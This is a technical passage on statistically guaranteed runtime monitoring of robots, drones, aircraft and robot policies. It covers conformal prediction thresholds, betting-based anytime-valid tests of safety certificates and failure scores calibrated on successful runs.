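$$(N+1)\times0.00025\ge1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\ge3{,}999 .$$

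The direct method needs only 19 runs for the same 95% guarantee. The 5,680 F-16 flights were barely enough for the indirect method, so the conformal formula set the radius at each step to the largest error in any flight at that step. With the indirect method, the 200 calibration runs for the car would have covered at most ten steps, and Lindemann and colleagues used only the direct method for the car.

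The union bound is wasteful because errors at neighbouring steps tend to occur in the same runs. If a gust makes the prediction wrong at step 150, it is probably still wrong at step 151, but the sum counts this flight twice. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid the sum by giving each run a single score, its largest weighted error:

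$$R=\max(\alpha_1R_1,\dots,\alpha_TR_T),$$

where $R_t$ is the prediction error at step $t$. If a new run's score is at most $C$, its error at every step is at most $C/\alpha_t$. One threshold therefore covers the whole run, and 19 calibration runs are again enough.

The weights matter because predictions are less accurate further ahead. Suppose the typical error is 10 mm for the next step and 200 mm for the last one. With equal weights, the late errors determine the threshold, and the radius might be 300 mm even for the next step. With weights of 1/10 and 1/200, the threshold would be 1.5 and the radii 15 mm and 300 mm. Cleaveland and colleagues optimise the weights on separate runs, so that the calibration scores stay exchangeable with the new run's score.

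Across 100 repetitions with a 95% coverage target, the union-bound regions contained a simulated pedestrian's whole path in 99.5% of runs and an F-16's altitude in 99.3%, so they were larger than necessary. The weighted score gave smaller regions, with coverage of 95.6% and 95.3%. The predictions were only 20 steps long for the pedestrian and 25 for the F-16.

Zhao and colleagues use the same kind of score in an STL monitor, but with simpler weights, dividing each error by the largest error at that step in a separate set of runs. In a second version, they calibrate the predicted value of each basic statement (the clearance, for example) rather than the whole state. This version is less cautious because using a radius around a state means treating every error as if it pointed straight at the obstacle.

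A drone can also come too close between two recorded steps. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) covers these gaps by assuming a known limit on how fast the state can change. For example, a drone that flies at most 2 m/s and records its position every 0.1 seconds is always within 0.05 seconds of a recorded position. It can move at most 0.1 m in that time, so adding 0.1 m to the error covers the gap.

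### Several possible futures

A single prediction is of little use when a run can continue in very different ways. A car at a crossroads may turn left, turn right or go straight on, and the average of these paths is one that no car takes. In *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) therefore calculate a separate robustness interval for each kind of manoeuvre, or mode.

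A diffusion model trained on 3,000 recorded trajectories generates many possible continuations from the current state, and a classifier sorts them by mode. Within each mode, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the continuations' robustness values form a preliminary interval. A conformal threshold from past runs of the same mode then moves both ends outwards or inwards so that the interval contains the true robustness with 90% probability.

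In one simulated test, the car was not allowed to turn right because the street on that side was one-way. A single interval for all manoeuvres had an average width of 15.4 and mixed safe and unsafe outcomes. Separate intervals for each manoeuvre had a combined width of 7.4 and correctly showed that the right turn was the unsafe choice. However, for the distance to another car, which was sufficient in every test run, the separate intervals were 18% wider in total than the single interval.

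Rare modes caused the most trouble, and some intervals were infinitely wide in a navigation task where the robot seldom took two of its four routes. The results of Cairoli and colleagues include modes with coverage of 86.2% and 86.6%, although they write that every mode reached the 90% target.

They measure coverage and width, not alarms or warning times. If an operator treated every interval that included negative values as an alarm, a missed failure would be a run that failed although the interval for its mode was entirely positive. The crossroads formulas cover the next 20 steps, which limits how early an alarm could come. Every approach to the one-way street would cause an alarm, even when the car goes straight on. Avoiding these false alarms would require knowing which manoeuvre the car will make.

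### A random moment or a whole episode

Operators may change the specification after deployment, and the monitor may have only a camera to check it with. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, train a network to estimate seven safety conditions, such as the clearance in front of a robot, from 64-by-64-pixel images. The monitor can check any formula that combines a fixed set of statements about these conditions with "and" and "or", without retraining. A single calibration can cover all these formulas because taking a minimum or maximum never enlarges the errors. If the network overestimates each of two clearances by at most 0.4, it also overestimates the smaller one by at most 0.4. For a tighter margin, Hoxha and colleagues recalculate the threshold for each formula from stored errors, without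 new data.

The formulas concern only the recent past, for example whether the front clearance was sufficient at each of the last five steps. The monitor therefore gives no advance warning. It labels the current step "safe" or "uncertain". A false alarm is a safe step labeled "uncertain", and a missed failure is an unsafe step labeled "safe".

Hoxha and colleagues compare two meanings of a 90% guarantee. In random-time calibration, they pick one random step from each calibration episode, and the guarantee applies to a random step of a new episode. In whole-episode calibration, the score is the largest error in each calibration episode, and the guarantee covers all steps of a new episode together. The table shows results for one of their monitors on a simulated crossroads and on traffic recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. Each condition has to hold for five steps in a row.

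| Condition | Steps that are safe | Labelled safe (random-time) | Unsafe steps labelled safe (random-time) | Labelled safe (whole-episode) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front clearance, crossroads | about 100% | 96.7% | – | 49.8% |
| Front clearance, Waymo | about 100% | 96.9% | – | 64.1% |
| Second condition, Waymo | 96% | 85.0% | 31.9% | 52.0% |
| Third condition, Waymo | 62% | 32.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |

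With whole-episode calibration, the monitor never labelled an unsafe step as safe, but it raised many false alarms, including on about half of all steps at the crossroads. Random-time calibration removed most of the false alarms, but the monitor then missed 31.9% of the unsafe steps for the second Waymo condition. The 90% guarantee still held because only 4% of all steps were unsafe. A random-time guarantee also allows the errors to occur together, for example in the last seconds before a collision.

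The same experiments confirm that a union bound requires a much larger margin. For front clearance over 17 steps at the crossroads, it needed 6.68 for a random-time guarantee, while the monitor in the table needed 0.56.

### Warning a test pilot in time

We have to calibrate a monitor on failures to limit the share of failures it misses. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) defines the miss rate as the probability of no warning given that the situation is unsafe, and sets the warning threshold using only unsafe examples. Nineteen such examples are enough for a miss rate of 5%, however rare failures are in operation. A system that always warns would also meet this requirement, so testers have to measure false alarms separately. In tests on driver warnings and robot grasping, many set-ups gave false alarms in less than 1% of safe cases.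 Misses may still be correlated, which hardly matters to a driver who faces one dangerous situation in a lifetime, but a company with a large fleet could have many misses at the same time.

In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to flight testing, where pilots fly risky manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known. In their simulated manoeuvre, the pilot commands the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A run becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor must warn the pilot at least 0.25 seconds before that. They drew the aircraft's parameters at random from a known range for each run, and simulated runs until 50 had become unsafe.

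Every 0.05 seconds, a linear model uses the latest three measurements to predict the aircraft's motion 0.25 seconds ahead. The monitor compares this prediction with examples from the simulated runs. The unsafe examples come from 0.25 seconds before each failure, and the score is

$$s(y)=\min_{y_u}\|y-y_u\|^2-\min_{y_s}\|y-y_s\|^2,$$

where $y$ is the prediction and $y_u$ and $y_s$ run through the unsafe and safe examples. A low score means that the prediction looks more like a failure than like a safe flight. To calibrate the monitor, Feldman and colleagues calculate the score of each unsafe example, leaving that example out of the comparison. For a miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the 49th smallest of the 50 scores, and the monitor raises an alarm at or below it. The lowest miss rate that 50 failures can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%.

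Using the same 50 failures for comparison and calibration would normally be a mistake, but *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, an earlier paper by Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), proves that it works for this kind of score. In that paper, a person watches a robot's runs and stops each one when it looks unsafe, so nobody has to write a formula. A more cautious observer stops the runs sooner, which makes the monitor warn sooner.

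In the flight tests, a missed failure is an unsafe run with no alarm at least 0.25 seconds before the failure. A false alarm is an alarm at any time during a safe run. The team calibrated the monitor on ten datasets and tested it on 500 runs. The average miss rate stayed below the permitted rate at every setting. The monitor also raised fewer false alarms than a limit on the current sideways acceleration and every other alternative except a limit on the predicted sideways acceleration. Comparing the prediction with examples is therefore mainly useful when the real safety limit cannot be checked during the flight, for instance because checking it requires a long structural calculation.

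A warning of 0.25 seconds leaves the pilot almost no time to end the manoeuvre, because people need about that long to react even to a signal they expect. An earlier warning would require predicting further ahead, which would probably be less accurate and cause more false alarms. The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft is like another random draw from the simulated range. If its rudder is more powerful than any in the simulations, the 5% limit no longer applies.

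## Testing a certificate continuously during deployment

A calibrated threshold stops being reliable when the real aircraft differs from the simulated ones, and every new run provides some evidence of whether this has happened. Operators will want to check this evidence after each run and act as soon as it is strong enough, but ordinary tests don't allow that. For example, the rule of four near misses in twenty flights has its stated false-alarm level only if the operator checks the count once, after the twentieth flight.

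### How repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose the drone's true near-miss rate is exactly at the certified limit of 5%. After every flight, the operator calculates the binomial p-value for all flights so far, which is the probability of at least as many near misses as observed if the rate is 5%, and raises an alarm if it is 5% or less. A near miss on the first flight raises an alarm, and so do two in the first seven flights, three in the first 16 or four in the first 28. Each test on its own has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the probability of at least one false alarm is 8% after 7 flights, 14% after 40 and 18% after 100. An operator who never stops checking is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

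*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) notes that the usual bounds on a robot's performance have the same weakness. The Bonferroni correction would help, but dividing a 5% error probability equally among 100 checks allows only 0.05% for each and leaves none for later checks.

### Betting against the certificate

A betting test replaces the p-value with the wealth of an imaginary gambler, who bets that failures are more common than the certificate allows. The gambler starts with a wealth of $M_0=1$. After an episode with cost $z_t$ between 0 and 1, the wealth becomes

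$$M_t=M_{t-1}\,\big(1+\lambda_t(z_t-\varepsilon)\big).$$

The stake $\lambda_t$ may depend on all earlier episodes but not on the current one. It must be at least 0 and below $1/\varepsilon$, which keeps the wealth positive.

For the drone, let $z_t$ be 1 for a near miss and 0 otherwise, with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and a stake of 5. A near miss multiplies the wealth by $1+5\times0.95=5.75$, and a good flight multiplies it by $1-5\times0.05=0.75$. At a true rate of 5%, the average factor is $0.05\times5.75+0.95\times0.75=1$, so the game is fair. At any lower rate, the gambler loses on average. The wealth therefore can't grow on average while the certificate holds, and Ville's inequality, which earlier limited the drone's chance of hitting a wall, now limits the chance of a false alarm:

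$$\Pr\big(M_t\ge1/\alpha\ \text{for some}\ t\big)\le\alpha .$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. The operator can check after every flight, for as long as the drone is in service, and the total chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%. As before, the chance $\delta$ that the certificate was wrong from the start must be added to this. Statisticians call a non-negative quantity like $M_t$ an e-process if, under the hypothesis being tested, its average value when testing stops is at most 1 for any stopping rule.

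Near misses on the first two flights raise the wealth to 33 and trigger the alarm. Three near misses anywhere in the first ten flights also trigger it. If the first ten flights are all good, the wealth falls to 0.056, and it then takes four near misses in a row to trigger the alarm.

The logarithm of the wealth shows how long an alarm usually takes, because it turns the product into a sum. If the true rate rises to 30%, the logarithm grows on average by

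$$0.3\ln5.75+0.7\ln0.75=0.323$$

per flight. It has to reach $\ln20=3.0$, which takes roughly 9 flights. At a true rate of 10%, however, the same calculation gives −0.084. The drone has twice as many near misses as the certificate allows, and a gambler with a stake of 5 still tends to lose money.

A smaller stake is better for detecting a smaller increase in the near-miss rate. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) describes bets that multiply the wealth by the outcome's probability under the suspected rate divided by its probability under the certified rate. For a suspected rate of 10%, the factors are $0.10/0.05=2$ for a near miss and $0.90/0.95=0.947$ for a good flight, which corresponds to a stake of 1.05. This is the best constant stake for that rate, but the logarithm of the wealth grows by only 0.0207 per flight on average. An alarm takes about 145 flights, during which the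 drone has 14 or 15 near misses, compared with about 7 at the certified rate.

Since nobody knows the new rate in advance, the gambler can bet half the money with a stake of 5 and half with a stake of 1.05, while the monitor watches the total. The total is also a fair game, so the false-alarm level doesn't change. To raise the alarm by itself, either half has to grow 40-fold instead of 20-fold. This takes about 11 flights for the first half at a true rate of 30%, and about 179 for the second at 10%.

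In some settings, a betting test can match any other valid test. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) covers models that allow a range of probabilities for each next step, limited by linear inequalities. For every monitor with a valid false-alarm level, there is a betting monitor that raises its first alarm no later, on every record the model allows.

### Risk that changes during deployment

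*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) argues that a monitor for a prediction model should ignore shifts that don't harm performance and allow continuous checks without more false alarms. Its method uses confidence sequences, error bars that hold at all times at once. The cost-based detector of Farid and colleagues ignores harmless shifts but doesn't allow such continuous checks, because its operator has to fix the number of new episodes in advance. For the same task, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected detection delay is shorter when the average loss increases more.

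Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average risk since deployment began, which can hide a recent deterioration. If the drone makes 1,000 flights with a near-miss rate of 2% and the rate then jumps to 10%, the average takes another 600 flights to reach 5%. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the current risk instead. The hypothesis is that at every time $t$, the expected cost of the next episode, given everything observed so far, is at most $\varepsilon$. The test doesn't assume a particular kind of shift or that episodes are independent.

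This condition is stricter than a certified average. Suppose all of a building's glass doors are on one floor, and the drone hits every one. The average risk over the whole building may be below 5%, but on that floor the failures come one after another and the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm is correct under Timans and colleagues' definition because the current risk is above the limit.

They choose the stake from the mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of the earlier costs:

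$$\lambda_t=\max\left(0,\;\min\left(\frac{\hat\mu-\varepsilon}{\hat\sigma^2+(\hat\mu-\varepsilon)^2},\;\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\right)\right).$$

The gambler bets nothing while the average cost is below the limit, so they don't lose money during long periods of good performance. The formula for the stake is approximate and can give one that is too small. When near misses occur at a rate of 30%, the stake settles at 0.92, and an alarm takes about 19 flights instead of 9.

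The worst-case detection delay that Timans and colleagues derive grows with the time before the shift, because the monitor first has to overcome the evidence from the good period. They shorten the delay with a sliding window that discards old observations, but note that a short window also makes false alarms more likely. Using the window only to set the stake doesn't add this risk, since any stake based on the past is allowed. The risk comes from removing old losses from the wealth itself, because every fresh start gives the monitor another chance of a false alarm.

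The tests used images in which unfamiliar pictures gradually replaced familiar ones, satellite photographs of the same places over several years, and about 12,000 recordings of a ship's gas turbine with a slowly degrading compressor. The permitted error rate and the false-alarm level were both 10%. Comparing the running average of the losses with the limit gave faster alarms but too many false ones. Among the methods with a guarantee, the betting test had the shortest delays. None of the tests involved a controller, and in all of them the correct answer was available after each prediction. The drone easily meets this last requirement because its depth sensor supplies the loss after each flight.

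### Checking a certificate function without noise

Evidence from episodes accumulates slowly because each episode gives only one number, while a certificate function gives one at every step. If the system has no random disturbances, a Lyapunov function must fall at every step, so a single rise proves that the certificate is wrong or the system has changed.

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, look for violations before the system reaches them. Their certificates are barrier functions in the form of neural networks. (Here positive values mean safe.) Instead of checking the whole state space, their monitor checks at each step only the states that the system could reach soon:

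1. It uses a model of the system and known limits on the commands to calculate a region that contains every state reachable within a chosen time.
2. If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor does nothing until the next step.
3. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and the unsafe one for a point where the barrier function is zero.
4. The network is linear within each of many small pieces of the state space, so checking the barrier condition in one piece means solving a few linear inequalities. The monitor checks the piece around the point it found, and then the neighbouring pieces within the region.
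5. If the condition fails in any of them, the monitor gives a warning.

In a simulation, a satellite approached another under a controller that issued a command every 0.1 seconds. A check took less than 16 milliseconds on average. One of the barrier functions was faulty. The monitor warned in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. It also found violations in another network, for which a conventional verifier had reached no result within two hours.

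The increase from 5 to 181 has a drawback. A longer prediction covers a larger region, and a warning means only that the condition fails somewhere in that region, possibly at a state the satellite would never have reached. The monitor also depends on the accuracy of its model. If a thruster is stronger than the modeled one, the satellite can leave the predicted region without warning.

### Accumulating evidence from noisy steps

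Random disturbances make a single step a poor test of a certificate. In the earlier example with gusts, $V=x^2$ falls on average but rises in half of all steps, so a monitor that reacted to every rise would be useless.

In October 2026, two groups published betting tests for this problem. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, cover any certificate that limits the average change of a function $V$ from one step to the next. Let $\ell_k$ be the average change that the certificate allows at step $k$. It is negative if $V$ has to fall. The score of the step is

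$$W_k=\frac{V(x_{k+1})-V(x_k)-\ell_k}{b_k},$$

where $b_k$ is a known limit on how far the numerator can fall below zero. The score is therefore never below −1, and its average is at most zero while the certificate holds. The wealth grows by a factor of $1+\lambda_kW_k$, with a stake between 0 and 1.

Their example is a robot that starts 10 units from its target. At each step, it moves 0.01 forwards with probability 3/4 or slips back 0.01 with probability 1/4. With the distance as $V$, the certificate requires an average decrease of 0.005 per step. For $b_k=0.02$, a forward step scores −1/4 and a slip scores 3/4, so the average score is zero. A hill between positions 3 and 7 then makes slips more likely. In the mildest version, the slip probability is 31.25% at the steepest point. Even there, the robot moves 0.00375 towards its target per step on average, so it will arrive, but more slowly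 than certified. An alarm would therefore be correct even though the robot is in no danger of failing.

If the certificate fails only on the hill, the monitor should bet only there. Giacobbe and colleagues choose the stake that would have earned the most on past scores, and compare three ways of weighting those scores. Uniform weighting treats all retained scores equally, temporal weighting favours recent ones, and spatial weighting favours those from states close to the current one. The best range of recency or distance is not known in advance, so the monitor splits its wealth among five ranges. It also keeps a reserve and opens new accounts every 256 observations, because an old account may have lost almost everything before a violation begins. For example, a constant stake of 5 on the drone leaves 0.001% of the initial wealth after 40 good flights.

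With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the monitor raises no alarm before the certificate's condition is first violated, however badly the gambler predicts. If a certificate has several conditions, the operator divides $\alpha$ among separate monitors.

Giacobbe and colleagues also prove how many observations are enough for detection. If the average score is at least $m$ at every step, no score exceeds 1, and an account with wealth $c$ uses a constant stake of $m/2$, the monitor raises an alarm within $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\beta$, provided that

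$$N\ge\frac{8}{m^2}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha c\beta}.$$

Halving the violation thus quadruples the time. If the robot slipped with probability 31.25% everywhere, $m$ would be 0.0625. With $\alpha=0.05$, $c=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the formula gives about 10,900 steps. The actual time would usually be much shorter, since with the best constant stake, wealth reaches 20 in about 300 steps on average.

The monitors were tested on simulated systems with added faults, in runs of up to 32,768 observations. The table shows how many of 50 runs led to an alarm. Where at least half did, it also gives the median delay, measured in observations. The linear-quadratic controller steers a mass along a line.

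| Fault | Steps that violate the condition | Uniform | Temporal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, heating 8% weaker | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, heating 12% weaker | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Water tanks, inflow bursts with probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, inflow bursts with probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear-quadratic controller, feedback 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
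| Linear-quadratic controller, feedback 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

Across all 18 faulty settings of these three systems, spatial weighting raised alarms in 83.8% of runs, compared with 29.7% for uniform weighting and 28.2% for temporal weighting. Most of the difference comes from the building, where weaker heating makes the condition fail only at some temperatures. The average score over a whole run is still negative, so a gambler who averages over everything has no reason to bet. On 16 learned controllers with neural certificates, the monitors tested whether $V$ rose on average under three strengths of fault. Spatial weighting raised alarms in 43.1% of runs, compared with about 11% for the other two.

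Spatial weighting has no advantage when the condition is violated everywhere. With 5% weaker feedback, every step violated the condition, yet each monitor missed the violation in more than half of the runs. The average score was only 0.00955, and by the formula for $N$, guaranteeing even a 50% chance of an alarm at that score takes more than 300,000 observations. Missing this violation does little harm, because the mass would still settle around its target even with 20% weaker feedback.

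### A threshold for runs of fixed length

The second paper, *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), focuses on barrier functions and on runs with a known maximum length. Its barrier function $B$ is never negative, doesn't rise on average, and is scaled to be at least 1 in every unsafe state. For the drone with a wall 5 m from its path, $B=x^2/25$ meets these conditions.

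The simplest monitor uses $B$ itself as the wealth. The ratio $B(x_t)/B(x_0)$ starts at 1 and can't grow on average, so the operator can raise an alarm when it reaches 20. For a drone that starts at 1 m, the ratio reaches 20 at 4.47 m, half a metre before the wall. For one that starts at 2 m, it would reach 20 at 8.9 m, well beyond the wall.

Cao and colleagues therefore bet on the changes $d_t=B(x_t)-B(x_{t-1})$ with an adjustable stake:

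$$M_{t+1}=M_t(1+\lambda_t d_{t+1}),\qquad \lambda_t=\min\left(\frac{\max(S_t,0)}{Q_t},\;100,\;\frac1{B(x_t)}\right).$$

$S_t$ is the sum of past changes and $Q_t$ the sum of their squares, and both shrink by 8% per step before the latest change is added. Without this decay, $S_t$ would equal $B(x_t)-B(x_0)$, so if a drone moved from 2 m to 0.5 m from its path and then began to drift away, the bet would stay at zero until the drone was more than 2 m away again. The limit $1/B(x_t)$ keeps the wealth from becoming negative, because $B$ can't fall by more than its current value.

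For a run of at most $T$ steps, the alarm threshold changes over time:

$$M_t\ge\frac{a^{T-t}}{\alpha}.$$

With $a=1$, the alarm threshold is always 20. With $a>1$, it starts higher and falls to 20 at the end, which suits a drone that wobbles harmlessly after take-off. With $a<1$, it starts lower and rises to 20, so the alarm can come sooner. The table gives the three settings that Cao and colleagues tested for $T=400$ and $\alpha=0.05$. The last column shows the highest false-alarm rate among 1,000 start states, each run 1,000 times, for a simple system with a provably valid barrier function.

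| Setting | Threshold at the start | Threshold at the end | Bound on false alarms per run | Highest observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 7.4 | 20 | 13.6% | 3.5% |
| Constant | 20 | 20 | 5% | 0.9% |
| Patient | 1,092 | 20 | 5% | 0.1% |

The 13.6% is the bound from Ville's inequality, $1/7.4$, where 7.4 is the lowest threshold. Cao and colleagues prove that if a threshold drops below 20 at any time, some process that satisfies the barrier condition will exceed the 5% level. The patient setting loses detections instead, because its threshold is never below the constant one.

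They also used the patient setting to test two systems with invalid barrier functions. In the first, an oscillator received an extra random push from step 100 onwards. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although none of them became unsafe. In the second, a neural network controlled another oscillator. 43% of runs became unsafe, and the monitor raised an alarm in 47%. Stopping each run at its alarm would have prevented just under half of the unsafe runs. In the rest, the alarm came too late or not at all.

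The most realistic test used a vision-language-action policy, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. In simulation, the robot arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. Cao and colleagues introduced six faults, such as rotating the arm's commands by 90° or 180°, or pushing the hand with a constant force. They used the permissive threshold with $\alpha=0.1$ over 300 steps, or 15 seconds. The same formula then allows false alarms in up to 27% of runs.

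No alarms occurred in 30 runs without a fault, which rules out a false-alarm rate above 9.5% with 95% confidence. Of 180 runs with a fault, 137 caused an alarm. The arm left the box in 83 of the 180 runs without intervention, and in 19 when the alarm stopped the arm. The median warning came 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds, before the exit. Many of the missed exits happened within 35 to 39 steps of the start, before the wealth had time to grow. The 19 exits were with the permissive setting. The arm would still have left the box in 40 runs with the constant threshold and in 65 with the patient one.

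The barrier functions for the arm are less well supported than the statistics built on them. Cao and colleagues trained each function on 20 fault-free runs and did not prove that it meets the barrier condition. Each function took as input 134 exact coordinates from the simulator, including the positions of all objects, which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors.

### What the false-alarm guarantee requires

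Betting tests need no independence, no model of the fault and no calibration runs, but they need a known limit on how much the gambler can lose in one step. For costs between 0 and 1 and for non-negative barrier functions, the limit follows from these bounds. Other cases require knowledge of the system, and a cautious limit can hide a violation. Suppose we knew only that the distance for Giacobbe's robot can't become negative and that the certificate never allows a rise. The monitor would then test whether the distance grows on average. It doesn't grow on any of the three hills in the experiments, so the monitor couldn't detect a violation. A limit that is too tight is worse, because the wealth could then become negative and Ville's inequality would no longer apply.

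Both papers also assume that the monitor sees the exact state. Suppose the drone hovers 1 m from its path and its sensor has random errors of about 10 cm. After a reading of 0.9 m, the next reading will be about 1 m on average, so $V=x^2$ seems to rise. A gambler who bets on a rise after low readings would therefore grow rich even though the drone never moved.

The false-alarm guarantee applies to the period over which the wealth accumulates. Cao and colleagues reset the wealth to 1 for each run, so at a false-alarm level of 5% per run, a hundred runs could produce five false alarms on average. An operator can keep the chance of any false alarm across all runs to 5% by starting at 2.5% and halving the level with each run, but the wealth must then reach 20,480 to raise an alarm on the tenth run. Carrying the wealth over from run to run avoids this, but it also carries over earlier losses.

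*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) shows how much these assumptions matter in a study of alarms on real streams of forecasts. A detector with a formal limit on false alarms fired in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The data violated one of the assumptions, and changing the detector could not fix that. The paper recommends running the deployed monitor on clean data and reporting how often it fires.

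### Why silence is weak evidence

A monitor that never bets keeps a wealth of 1 forever. As *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* points out, its false-alarm level is valid, but it detects nothing. How to interpret the absence of an alarm therefore depends on the stake, the size of the violation and the time available. If the drone's near-miss rate doubles from 5% to 10%, there is about a 58% chance that 100 flights pass without an alarm, even with the best constant stake.

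A monitor of a certificate function tests the condition only at the states the system visits, so running it longer doesn't help with situations that never occur. If a drone has flown only in still air, its monitor provides no evidence about wind. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) proves that its test of a simulator stays valid for every way of choosing actions, even if the controller reacts to the monitor's wealth. In exchange, the test can't detect errors in the simulator's predictions for actions that the controller never takes. If a cautious controller avoids sharp turns, even years without an alarm would not show whether the certificate holds in a sharp turn.

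## Failure scores for robot policies, calibrated on successful runs

Betting tests need a cost after each episode or a certificate function at each step, and both are hard to find for a robot that folds towels. Anyone can see at the end whether the towel is folded, but halfway through there is no clearance to measure and no known function that should be decreasing. Cao and colleagues could use a barrier function for their robot arm because they defined "unsafe" as leaving a box, but an arm can stay inside its box and still fail to open a drawer.

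Policies for such tasks usually learn by imitating human demonstrations. Many are generative and turn random noise into a short sequence of future actions, called a chunk, that suits the current camera images. The robot carries out the first few actions, then the policy generates a new chunk. Many vision-language-action models do the same, with a written instruction as an extra input. A monitor for such a policy computes a score at every step, for example how unusual the images are, and raises an alarm when the score is higher than it normally is in successful runs.

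### A threshold that changes during the run

The normal value of a score depends on the stage of the task. Grasping a towel usually produces higher scores than reaching for it, so a constant threshold that tolerates normal grasps is too high for the rest of the run. Functional conformal prediction treats the scores of a whole run as one curve and gives a threshold for each step. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) both use it.

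They divide the successful runs into two groups, $A$ and $B$. Let $S_i(t)$ be the score of run $i$ at step $t$. Group $A$ gives the mean curve

$$\mu(t)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}S_i(t)$$

and a width $w(t)$, which can be constant or can follow how much the scores vary at each step. Each run in group $B$ then gets a single number, its largest deviation above the mean curve in units of the width:

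$$D_i=\max_t\frac{S_i(t)-\mu(t)}{w(t)} .$$

If group $B$ has $n$ runs, let $q$ be the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of these numbers. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score exceeds

$$h(t)=\mu(t)+q\,w(t).$$

Suppose the mean score is 2 with a width of 1 while the robot reaches for the towel, and 6 with a width of 3 while it grasps the towel. Group $B$ has 19 runs and $\alpha$ is 5%, so $q$ is the largest of the 19 deviations, say 1.5. The threshold is then 3.5 during the reach and 10.5 during the grasp. If someone pulls the towel away during the reach and the score rises to 5, the monitor raises an alarm, but it would not with a constant threshold of 10.5.

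A new run crosses the threshold at some step exactly when its deviation $D$ is larger than $q$. One score per run therefore covers every step, as in the method of Cleaveland and colleagues. If the new run is successful and exchangeable with those in group $B$, the probability of at least one alarm during the run is at most $\alpha$. Römer and colleagues use the absolute deviation, $|S_i(t)-\mu(t)|$, which can only raise the threshold, so the limit of $\alpha$ still holds.

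Experiments on real robots often have too few successful runs for the chosen $\alpha$. Xu and colleagues aimed for 5% but had only 12 to 23 successful runs in group $B$ for their physical robot. With 12 runs, the lowest false-alarm rate they could guarantee using ranks is 1/13, or 7.7%. Römer and colleagues used ten successful runs for each of their two physical tasks and averaged their results over targets from 1% to 10%. Even if they had set none of the ten aside for the mean curve, they could not have guaranteed a false-alarm rate below 9.1%. They also trained one of their scores on the same runs that set its threshold, and they acknowledge that their proof requires separate runs.

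### Missed failures

The band limits false alarms only. Like Agia, Römer and colleagues state that a bound on missed failures would require failure data.

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) ran a fixed controller in many training environments and trained a network to predict failure from the history of sensor readings. Training minimised a PAC-Bayes bound on the network's errors. The predictor has guaranteed limits on both false alarms and missed failures in new environments from the same distribution, and the engineer can trade one against the other. They tested it on a drone and on a robot arm that grasps objects.

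Collecting failures is easy in a simulator but can be expensive or dangerous on a real robot, and the collected set may still be incomplete. Xu and colleagues show six ways a single policy fails to put a square nut on a peg, including dropping it early, dropping it late and leaving it tilted. A predictor trained on some of these failures may miss the others. Without failure data, the detection rate depends entirely on the choice of score, and we can only measure it in tests.

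### Scoring what the robot sees and what it plans

The best score in the tests by Xu and colleagues measures how unfamiliar an observation is. They train a network $f$ on observations $O$ from successful demonstrations to transform them into random noise centred on zero. For a new observation they compute

$$Z=O+f(O,0)$$

and use the squared length of $Z$ as the score. An unfamiliar observation tends to end up farther from zero. Computing this takes about 0.04 seconds per step. An earlier method by Agia and colleagues, STAC, generates 256 chunks at every step and measures how much the predictions change from one step to the next. It took 1.45 seconds, too long for the physical robot.

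Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Random guessing gives 50%. With the best failure score chosen separately for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in four simulated tasks and 74% on a two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. An operator would not know in advance which score to choose.

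An unfamiliar scene doesn't always lead to failure, because a policy can often cope with a new object or a changed background. Römer and colleagues therefore combine a score for unfamiliar observations with one for uncertain actions. They generate a batch of chunks from the same observation, divide the space around the robot's hand into cells, and compute the entropy of the planned positions for each future step:

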